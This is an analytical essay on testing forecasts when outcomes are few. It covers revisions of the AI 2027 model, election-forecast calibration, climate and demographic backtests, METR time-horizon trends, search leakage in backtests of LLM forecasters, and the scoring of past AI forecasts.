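Running a model thousands of times covers uncertainty about its inputs, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, the median date for fully automated coding moved 3 to 5 years later, which is some evidence of how large such mistakes can be. The date moved mainly because the new model handled the automation of research differently. The change of model affected the authors' views more than all the new evidence since April. Until August 2026, the new model also left out the time that companies need to retrain their AI after finding a better algorithm.

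Such revisions suggest roughly how much to widen a forecast. Suppose a model gives a date with a standard deviation of 2 years, and past corrections suggest that mistakes in the model typically move the date by 3 years. If the two kinds of error are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 years. A forecaster who reported only the 2 years would omit the larger source of error.

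The August update widened its forecasts by judgment. Halstead's version of the model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also put AC later than the model did, as in December 2025, when the model's median was late 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. This habit came from the original *AI 2027* model, whose median for a slightly harder milestone was December 2028. Lifland's instinct had been 2030, which looked better in hindsight. Lifland made a smaller adjustment for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

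Halstead didn't give a formula for the cuts, but a mixture comes very close to them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is useless, in which case the forecaster falls back on a simple prior. Laplace's rule, counting from 2012, gives an 18% chance by January 2030 and 36% by January 2035. The mixtures are

by January 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 18% = 60%

by January 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 36% = 79%

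Writing the adjustment this way makes it easier to criticise. Someone who trusts the model less can raise the 20%, and someone who dislikes Laplace's rule can replace the 18% and 36%. You can't tell from the cuts alone which beliefs produced them, because a one-third chance that the model is useless, with fallback probabilities of 40% and 60%, would give the same 60% and 80%.

Widening a forecast should normally make both very early and very late dates more likely, yet Lifland and Halstead both expected unknown problems to delay AC. Their expectation has some merit, because a model is more likely to omit an obstacle nobody has thought of than to include an imaginary one. But a model can also omit ways around an obstacle or underestimate how much AI will speed up research. The surprise that Lifland and colleagues reported in November was of this second kind, so an adjustment that only moved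 the predicted date of AC later would have made the forecast worse.

Widening matters most when a model gives a probability close to 0 or 100%. Gelman and colleagues point out that election models usually leave out events such as the death of a candidate. This makes little difference to a range that should contain the result half the time, but it matters for one that should contain it 95% of the time. Logarithmic scoring is another reason to be careful at the extremes. If the right probability is 90% and a forecaster says 99%, their expected score is worse by 0.14. If the right probability is 99% and they say 90%, it is worse by only 0.07. A forecaster who can't tell which mistake they are making should therefore stay closer to 90% than to 99%.

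## Testing a model on few outcomes: the case of election forecasts

When forecasters widen a forecast by judgment, they can't tell whether they have widened it enough. Election forecasters can at least compare their models with results, but they have few results because the US elects a president only once every four years.

### How election forecasters test their models

A model will usually fit the elections used to build it. To get a fairer test, forecasters leave out one election, estimate the model from the others, predict the missing result, and repeat this for each election. This test is flawed because its "forecast" of 2016 draws on the results of 2020, which nobody had in 2016.

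FiftyPlusOne, a polling site that forecast the 2026 congressional elections, tests its model on past elections using only information available at the time. Its test forecast dated July 2018 used the polls, expert ratings and fundraising figures available that month, and results from earlier elections only. In 2,129 such forecasts of individual races, the favourite lost 83 times. But the people who design a model still know how past elections turned out. FiftyPlusOne gives polls extra weight when they disagree sharply with other evidence, and notes that this helped the model get some 2012 Senate races right. The rule may not help as much in a new election.

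Forecasters also check how often results fall inside their intervals. A 95% interval should miss about one presidential election in twenty, or one every 80 years. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the result only 80% of the time. Over ten elections, the model would still have a 38% chance of missing at most once and so appearing well calibrated.

Scoring every state, or every House seat, on every day of the campaign produces far more forecasts to check. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but Gelman and colleagues point out that these came from only a few election years. FiftyPlusOne measured roughly 100,000 past errors, one for each seat in each week, but because its data cover only about ten elections, it set the chance of extreme misses as if it had about ten observations.

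A large set of races can still expose severe overconfidence. In *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) found that events that should occur once in 10,000 elections, according to existing models of congressional elections, happen almost every year. They tested their own model on more than 10,000 races over six decades, according to Harvard's *researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023).

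### How many elections a test needs

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to show that a forecaster is better than chance. They asked when the forecaster would have a 95% chance of having called more elections correctly than a pundit who picks each winner by tossing a coin.

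| Forecaster's chance of picking the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had picked three winners out of four, which corresponds to the 75% row. After one election, a forecaster with that skill has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level.

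Testing calibration can take much longer. Suppose the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 89% every time. This forecaster needs 7 elections (28 years) to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. The same forecaster needs 492 years against someone who always says 80%, and 2,588 years against someone who always says 85%.

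The last number is so large because the Brier score favours whichever of the two forecasts is closer to the observed frequency. The 89% forecaster beats the 85% forecaster only if favourites win more than 87% of the time, so the frequency has to settle within 2 points of its true value. If p is the true probability and g is the gap between the two forecasts, then

elections needed ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p)/(g/2)²

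The 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement. For p = 0.89 and g = 0.04, the formula gives about 660 elections, close to the exact answer of 647. Halving g quadruples the number of elections needed.

Grimmer and colleagues say that scoring by average absolute error gives the same answer, but this seems to be a mistake. On that score, a forecast of 89% beats one of 85% whenever favourites win more than half the time, which is 97% likely after only three elections. But absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts, so this faster result is not evidence that 89% is the better forecast.

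Both calculations generously assume that the forecaster's skill never changes, that elections are independent of each other, and that the coin-tossing pundit knows nothing about the forecast. The calibration example also assumes that the favourite's chance is the same every time. In practice, forecasters keep changing their methods. Nate Silver's *flipr midterms model methodology* (2026) says that nearly every component of the model has changed at some point since 2010, and raises the question of whether it is still the same model. Part of its track record therefore comes from versions that are no longer in use.

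Still, the figure of 2,588 years is less discouraging than it sounds, because the expected Brier scores of the 85% and 89% forecasters differ by only 0.0016 and few decisions would depend on which of them was right.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia. Grimmer and colleagues show why these add so little. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of calling every state correctly. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ the correlation between results in the same election. After T elections with N states each,

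variance of the measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

More states shrink only the first term. The second shrinks only with more elections. The effective sample size of one election is therefore

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent results is 50/25.5, or about two. Using a thousand counties instead would still give about two. Ten elections would therefore provide about 20 independent results instead of 500. If a forecaster called 90% of the states correctly, the standard error of that figure would be 7 percentage points instead of 1.3.

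The 0.5 is only an illustration, but polling errors in November 2026 were at least that similar across races. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares polls with results in 27 races for governor and the Senate. Polls understated the Democrats' margin in 26 of them, and the average understatement was about 4 points. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 26 of the 27 would go the same way about once in 2.4 million elections.

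The individual errors varied around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. If 4 points is a typical shared error, the correlation between races is 4²/(4² + 3²), or 0.64, and the 27 races provide about as much information as one and a half independent races. We can't tell from one election what is typical, and the shared error in 2026 was probably larger than in the previous two midterms, so the usual correlation may be lower.

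The formula also treats every state as equally hard to call, when most are easy. Grimmer and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic simulation, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drawing a thousand elections from it. When they used Brier scores for the states, 21 elections (84 years) were needed to distinguish this perfect forecaster from The Economist's model, and 14 to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's out-of-date 2016 forecast. When they used the absolute error in electoral votes, even a thousand elections were too few to distinguish it from The Economist's model. State results therefore help, but a forecaster can be better across the states and worse at picking the president, because the winner depends on a few large, close states.

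Real forecasts have been just as hard to tell apart by accuracy. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on the economy and other fundamentals. From 2008 to 2020, the average error in the two-party vote was 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 points for the fundamentals forecasts. The poll-based forecasts did better in 2008 and 2012, and worse in 2016 and 2020. The similar average errors are surprising because fundamentals forecasts come out weeks or months earlier and use only a handful of numbers.

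However, the comparison favors the forecasts based on fundamentals. Their figure for each year is the error of an average of at least ten forecasts, in which opposite errors cancel, whereas the poll-based forecasts are scored individually. In the four elections before 2008, the same kind of average missed by 3.2 points.

### What vote margins add

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on The Economist's model, agrees that results alone can't rank reasonable forecasts. But in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects to judging forecasts only by whether they picked the winner. Forecasts based on fundamentals correctly predicted the winners and approximate margins of the elections from 1984 to 1996, none of which was a toss-up. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who started in 1980 and picked the winner 85% of the time would not clearly beat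 a coin flip until 2028. Gelman answered that this calculation still counts only winners.

A rough calculation supports Gelman. Suppose one forecaster's predicted vote shares are typically off by 2 points and another's by 4, with independent errors. After 7 elections, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of having the lower average squared error. If the winning candidates' vote shares are typically within about 3 points of 50%, it would take about 85 elections to identify the better forecaster as reliably by counting correct calls. But margins don't help much when forecasters are closely matched. Distinguishing typical errors of 2.0 and 2.2 points would take about 300 elections, so Grimmer and colleagues are right that nobody can say which of the serious forecasters is best.

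G. Elliott Morris, who has built models for The Economist, FiveThirtyEight and FiftyPlusOne, thinks a coin flip is the wrong baseline for an election forecast, because it would give Democrats an even chance in heavily Republican Wyoming. A better baseline is a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time, and doing worse than that pundit would reflect more poorly on a model than doing worse than a coin flip.

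Vote shares can even be used to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses forecasting models to estimate the chance that a single vote decides an election. Suppose a million people vote, and the forecast for a candidate's vote share is a normal distribution with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The height of the curve at 50% then implies about a 1 in 83,000 chance of an exact tie. This estimate depends on the shape of the curve, which past vote shares provide some evidence about.

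Gelman also sees no reason to demand 95% certainty before using a forecast. After one election, the forecaster in the 75% row is three times as likely to be ahead of the coin-tosser as behind. Someone who has to decide where to spend campaign money this year should listen to that forecaster, even though proof would take 96 years. If they refused to use any model, they would be relying on a pundit with no better record.

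Grimmer and colleagues accept that such models teach political scientists something about elections, but they object to publishing the probabilities, because nobody can check whether a shift from 60% to 70% means more than a commentator's change of mood. This is a fair reason not to read much into small shifts, but a weaker one for ignoring the forecast altogether.

### Rejecting a model before the result

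Forecasters can find some flaws in a model before the election by checking whether its implications are plausible. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight gave a 95% interval of 42% to 60% for Biden's share of the vote in Florida, a closely fought state. Its forecast also implied that if Donald Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the presidency. Gelman and colleagues found both implausible. Trump would be very unlikely to win a state as Democratic as California except in a national landslide.

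They suspected that the model had too little correlation between states. With N equal-sized states, each with a standard deviation of s,

national standard deviation = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

For 50 states to give a national standard deviation of 2 points, each state's standard deviation must be 2.1 points if the correlation between states is 0.9, but 3.6 points if it is 0.3. A model that sets the correlation too low can therefore have a sensible national forecast only if its state forecasts are too wide.

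The same kind of check worked on The Economist's own model. At one point it gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which the modelers thought was too high. They looked for the cause and found bugs in the code and between-state correlations that were too low. Correcting these lowered the figure only to 98%, so an odd result can be a good reason to look for mistakes even if it is not far wrong.

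Gelman and colleagues also translate win probabilities back into votes. A 60% chance of winning means the race is nearly tied, even though a 60% share of the vote would be a landslide. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points and the candidate needs 50%, a 60% chance of winning implies an expected vote of only 50.5%. With the same standard deviation, someone who expects 52% should give the candidate an 84% chance. Reconciling an expected vote of 52% with a 60% chance would take a standard deviation of about 8 points and a 95% interval from 36% to 68%, which is absurdly wide for a national election.

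Such a check could have helped in 2016, when Natalie Jackson's model at The Huffington Post gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning. That implies an expected result about two standard deviations above what she needed. If she was expected to clear that threshold by 2 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 1 point, and polls often miss in the same direction by more than that. In an article for the Center for Politics, Jackson explains that the model allowed for less uncertainty as election day approached, and that she had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective. The estimate rose from 84% at the start of October to 98%, even as some polls showed the race tightening.

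### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the best-known forecasts put the presidential race close to 50–50, and Trump won all seven swing states, which can easily happen when states share polling errors. A 50% forecast gets the same score whoever wins, so the result can't show whether 50% was right. Trump also won the popular vote, to which FiveThirtyEight had given about a 30% chance and the prediction markets about 25%. FiftyPlusOne calls the 30% forecast better calibrated, but it gave the actual result only 1.2 times as much probability as the markets did.

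In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final probabilities of a Democratic majority:

| Forecaster or market | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

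The Senate result favours FiftyPlusOne over The Economist by about 1.6 to one, and Silver Bulletin over FiftyPlusOne by 1.04 to one. Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne beat the prediction market Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from the start of August. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 95 days contain only two outcomes, and the same national swing drove both. Once the Democrats had won, whichever forecast had given them the higher probability on a given day was bound to score better for that day.

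The errors in FiftyPlusOne's seat counts are more useful for improving its model than its Brier score is. Its House forecast has a Brier score of 0.0003, which is almost perfect. But according to Strength In Numbers' *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (2026), its median forecasts for the Democrats were 53 Senate seats and roughly 240 House seats. They won 56 and at least 255, though the Senate result was probably well within the model's range.

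Comparing vote shares also exposes errors that comparing winners would miss. On election day, *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) quoted a forecast by a Harvard and Caltech team that Democrats would win 54.0% of the two-party House vote. Their actual lead of nearly 14 points implies a share of about 57%, so the forecast was too low. In 2020 the error went the other way, when polls showed a Democratic lead of about 7 points and the party won by 3. A forecaster who shifts every future estimate towards the Democrats because of 2026 could easily make the next forecast worse.

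Rankings of pollsters have the same problem. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared final polls in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson by 7.2 in the four races it polled. Every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrats' support. A pollster with a constant lean towards the Democrats would have looked accurate that year because its bias happened to offset this error.

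Comparisons of forecasters can also depend on when the scoring starts. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that the New York Times found prediction markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign but beat them near the end. By then the forecasts and polls had become stale.

### Testing many places at once

Earthquake forecasters wait even longer for outcomes. A fault may produce a large earthquake only once in several centuries, so forecasters test their forecasts for many places together. If 200 faults that are far apart each have a 1 in 200 chance of a large earthquake every year, seismologists can expect about ten large earthquakes in a decade.

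In an experiment called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models, seismologists divided California and its surroundings into thousands of small cells. Competing teams forecast where earthquakes of roughly magnitude 5 and above would strike from 2006 to 2010. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred, enough to compare the forecasts usefully after only five years.

But 17 of the 31 earthquakes belonged to one sequence, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico and others associated with it. Counting that sequence once leaves at most 15 independent events. Most of the 31 were moderate, so a model could have predicted them well and still be badly wrong about the rare earthquakes that destroy cities. Testing a model in more places helps when the places are far enough apart to behave independently and the test includes events like the one we want to forecast.

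AI forecasters could try something similar by asking when AI will automate work in fifty professions or twenty countries. But while earthquakes in New Zealand and California have little to do with each other, the same few AI models could automate accounting and law in every country at about the same time. The outcomes for fifty professions would therefore be correlated, more like the results from fifty states in one election.

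### Scoring AI forecasts with few outcomes

The question "Will the 50% time horizon pass 100 hours by the end of 2027?" has the same answer whether the horizon reaches 101 hours or 1,000. A forecaster who instead gives a median and an interval for the time horizon can learn how far off they were and in which direction.

Dates carry extra information in the same way. Suppose forecaster A expects an Automated Coder (AC) at the start of 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and forecaster B expects it at the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of two years. If AC arrives in mid-2030, the question "AC by the end of 2030?" resolves yes, which favours A by 1.4 to one because A gave "yes" a higher probability. Scoring the date itself favours B by eleven to one.

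Gelman's check also works on dates. If a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, using a symmetric bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the median is around mid-2028 and there is about a 22% chance that AC had already arrived by the start of December 2026. If the forecaster is sure it hadn't, the curve needs a different shape.

Asking many questions about the same year adds little evidence. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten benchmark scores every quarter, or forty a year, and any two errors within a year have a correlation of 0.6. The forty questions provide as much evidence as 40/(1 + 39 × 0.6), or 1.64, independent ones. Eighty questions would raise that only to 1.65. A second year of forty questions would double the evidence if its errors were independent of the first year's, but a mistaken belief about how fast AI is improving could easily cause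 errors in both years.

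## Testing a method on the past

Forecasters who can't wait years for new outcomes can test a method on old ones. In a backtest, they apply the method to the data available at some past date and compare its forecasts with what followed. To backtest a trend in a benchmark score, for example, a forecaster would:

1. set aside every score published after December 2020
2. fit the trend to the scores that remain
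3. extend the trend to December 2021 and record how far off it was
4. move the starting date forward by a month and repeat.

It helps to also test a crude method, such as assuming that the score won't change, because an error of ten points means little until we know the crude method's error.

If a method makes a year-ahead forecast every month for five years, the 60 errors overlap. Forecasts made in January and February have eleven months in common, so an unexpected breakthrough in June throws off both. If each month's surprises are independent, the 60 forecasts provide about as much information about the method's average error as five independent forecasts would. Forecasting every day would produce about 1,800 errors but about the same amount of evidence.

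### Climate projections

Climate modellers have published forecasts of global warming since 1970, and enough time has passed to check them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations within the margin of error, four were too high and three too low.

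The modellers published these projections before the warming happened, which makes this a stronger test than an ordinary backtest. Modellers also run their models on past decades (hindcasts), but they have sometimes tuned the models to fit those decades.

A projection can fail because the modeller got the physics wrong or because emissions differed from the modeller's assumptions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences on the Earth's energy balance. They did this for each model and for the real world, and 14 of the 17 projections then agreed with observations. The best-known projection that failed the simpler test is the middle scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988, which had 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, and correcting for that leaves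 about 21% too much warming for a given amount of forcing (1.54/1.27), which is within the margin of error.

The correction can also show that a forecast was lucky. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell scores 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 after the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. Several models of that time left out how slowly the oceans warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes largely cancelled out.

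The average score is 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the rise from 10 to 14 passing projections doesn't show that the physics was better than the temperature forecasts. More projections pass partly because uncertainty about the real forcing widens the margin of error. RealClimate (2019), a climate scientists' blog, adds that some kinds of forcing warm the planet more than others, which complicates the correction. The projections also aren't independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen's team and all 17 concern the same planet.

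Scott Alexander similarly defended Cotra's biological anchors report by tracing most of the error in its forecast of 2050 to a single input. But anyone who relied on that forecast still planned around the wrong date, whichever part of the report caused the error.

### Demographic forecasts of US elections

Political commentators have often predicted a lasting majority for one party from trends in the age, race or education of voters. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, backtested this idea on the presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they fitted a model of how people voted given their age, gender, race, income, education and type of neighbourhood. They then applied the model to the actual voters in later elections, up to five ahead. This amounts to perfect knowledge of demographic change, whereas a real forecaster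 would have had to predict who those voters would be.

Even so, forecasts of the next election had a typical error 22.1% larger than predicting an even split every time would have given. Demographic change was too slow to matter much. The shift the model predicted between elections was about an eighth the size of a typical real shift. Groups of voters also changed their allegiance, and the parties changed their platforms, often in the direction that demographic change would suggest.

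More detailed models fitted the data better but did not forecast better. Compared with a model that ignored demographics, the basic version had a 7% smaller error on individual votes within an election, and the most detailed version had an 18% smaller error. But the most detailed version was no better at predicting later elections. A close fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence that a method can forecast.

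The comparison with an even split is a little unfair, because it was not obvious in 1952 that presidential elections would stay so close. In elections to Congress, where Democrats controlled the House for decades, predicting an even split did worse than predicting that the last result would repeat. A forecaster could have predicted a repeat without hindsight, and for presidential elections the demographic forecasts did about as well as that rule. It is fairer to conclude that demographics added nothing. Even this conclusion is based on few results, since forecasting up to five elections ahead gives as many as 75 forecasts of only 17 elections.

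The climate modellers got some inputs wrong, but the relationship between forcing and warming held. The demographic study had perfect inputs, but the relationship between demographics and votes kept changing. A forecast that goes from computing power to AI capability can fail in both ways, so its inputs and the relationship it assumes are worth testing separately.

### A backtest of the time-horizon trend

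When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every four months more recently. November 2026 was 20 months away, so the two trends imply

1 hour × 2^(20/7) = 7 hours

1 hour × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.2 months. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR originally gave the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes.

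| Doubling time | Forecast starting from 28 minutes | Starting from 1 hour | Starting from 94 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 15 hours | 32 hours | 50 hours |

The result of 27 hours favors the faster trend, since it is inside that trend's range and far above the slower trend's. If a trend extended over 20 months is typically off by one doubling, 27 hours is about six times as likely under the four-month trend as under the seven-month one. But METR measured the start and end points on different tasks, and its previous change of tasks, in January 2026, cut one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the latest change typically adds an independent error of that size, the ratio falls to about two to one.

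The old tasks can't be used to answer the question because they are too easy for the latest models. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks would be more informative, though it might fail nearly all of them. METR also needs to keep handling its human testers' results the same way. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28–47%.

The backtest could give the opposite result with a different set of tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents had a 50% horizon of only about two hours in October 2026, so even the seven-month trend looks too fast. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's series begins in 2026 and has no March 2025 value to start from.

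Extending either trend is simple arithmetic, but choosing between them in March 2025 was hard. The seven-month trend had six years of data behind it, while the faster one rested on a short run of models and could have been due to chance. Backtesting both methods wouldn't have helped much, because six years of data provide only about five independent year-ahead tests. Almost all of those come from before growth sped up, so they couldn't show how long a speed-up tends to last. Epoch AI had similar trouble with the benchmark WeirdML V2, which had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models appeared, too few to reliably detect a change in the trend.

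There was even a good argument for expecting a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are about 9 minutes and one hour, so leading models had covered much of the easier range shortly before March 2025. A forecaster who had noticed this could reasonably have chosen the slower trend, and their forecast would have been too low for METR's tasks.

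A forecaster who gave the trends equal weight would have had a median of about 15 hours, less than one doubling below the 27 hours that METR measured. In March 2025 that forecast would have been easier to defend than the forecast of 32 hours, though it turned out to be less accurate.

### How a backtest flatters a method

Anyone who now recommends extending the most recent year's trend already knows that this worked for time horizons. Even if the code uses only data from before March 2025, the forecaster has used the outcome to pick the method. The same applies to smaller choices, such as which models to include or whether to fit a straight line or a curve.

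People also tend to publish the methods that worked. A useless method with an even chance of beating a simple rule in each of five independent tests has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. But if a forecaster tries 20 such methods with independent results, there is a 47% chance that at least one wins all five (1 − (31/32)²⁰). A reader who sees only that one will trust it far too much. Variants of a single method usually succeed or fail together, so trying 20 of them is less likely to produce a lucky perfect score, but the reader still needs to know how many the forecaster tried.

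Calvo and colleagues avoid selective reporting by including results for official vote counts, open-seat elections, Congress, party identification and several richer models, most of which also failed. Hausfather and colleagues searched the early literature for every projection that met fixed criteria, so they couldn't leave out the inaccurate ones.

The data may also have changed since the forecast date. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 10 and the second by 17. A backtest that starts in late 2025 but uses the revised figures gives the forecaster a trend that nobody could have seen at the time. METR has published both sets of figures, so a forecaster can use the old ones, but this is impossible if an organisation overwrites its data.

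### Rerunning AI forecasters on old questions

People can't forget what happened, so nobody can find out in 2026 what they would have forecast in 2025 unless they wrote it down. Using a language model seems to offer a way around this. Researchers can give the model a question from 2023, let it search only material from before the question opened, and score its answer immediately. They can run hundreds of questions this way before one new question resolves.

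The test is fair only if the model has no information from after the forecast date, but its training data may contain some. If a model trained on text from 2024 is asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, it may recall the answer instead of forecasting it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting (2026)* compares questions that resolved before the end of the model's training data with questions that resolved afterwards. A better score on the earlier questions suggests a leak, but those questions may also have been easier. The comparison therefore adjusts for difficulty, using measures such as the forecasts people made at the time.

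Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from before that date. The paper's alternative splits the model's reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became known, and makes the model redo any answer that relies on later facts. This reduces leakage of later information, but because it checks only the stated reasons, it could miss an answer that is based on the known outcome but justified with plausible earlier evidence.

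Web search is the other way answers can leak into a test on past questions. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. They used an AI model to judge what the pages revealed about the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample.

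| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since their original date. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Some old articles had links to recent news beside them, and others gave the wrong date for their last update. Even an omission could reveal the answer. One question from 2021 asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 with no war in it.

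El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved a model's forecasts. They used 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so that it couldn't have seen the answers in training. The Brier score was 0.244 without any documents and 0.242 with documents free of later information, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With only the pages that leaked major information, the score was 0.108, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from the leaks.

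The drop from 0.24 to 0.11 is probably larger than the effect in an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model didn't have to find those pages among dozens that didn't. If leaks had this effect on 41% of questions and none on the rest, the average score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, which is still enough to make a system with almost no forecasting skill look useful.

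Removing pages that reveal later events may not be enough, because those events also affect which pages a search engine ranks highly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with it only in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same restriction shows no such pattern.

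Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using copies of the web saved before the outcome and a model whose training ended before then. But such a model is older, and often weaker, than the one people want to rely on. Leaks of later information are also worst for long-range questions. In the Google searches, 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Testing whether AI could have foreseen five years of AI progress would therefore require much more careful safeguards than a test over a few months.

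### When the milestone would change the trend

Even a backtest without leaks tests a method only under past conditions. An Automated Coder (AC) would speed up AI research, and METR's time horizon data doesn't cover any period after that. A trend that passes every backtest from 2019 to 2026 could therefore be wrong as soon as AC arrives.

We also can't learn much from the past about how strongly AI will speed up AI research, because the effect was small for most of the period. Suppose horizons would have doubled three times in 2025 without AI's help, and that AI made progress 5% faster. Horizons would then have doubled 3.15 times, making them 11% longer at the end of the year. METR's confidence intervals are far too wide for us to detect a difference that small. Models with and without this speedup would both pass the backtest, but their predicted arrival dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher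 could differ by years.

The effect is now larger, but much of the evidence is inside companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A backtest on public data could therefore support the old trend even after the pace had changed.

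## Scoring forecasters on AI questions that have already resolved

We can also score the forecasts that people made at the time, and enough of these have resolved to show a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. In a March 2025 article, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics called this hype, but many of the article's numbers for 2026 turned out to be too low.

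### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability that each group gave to four results that AI went on to achieve. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

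| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

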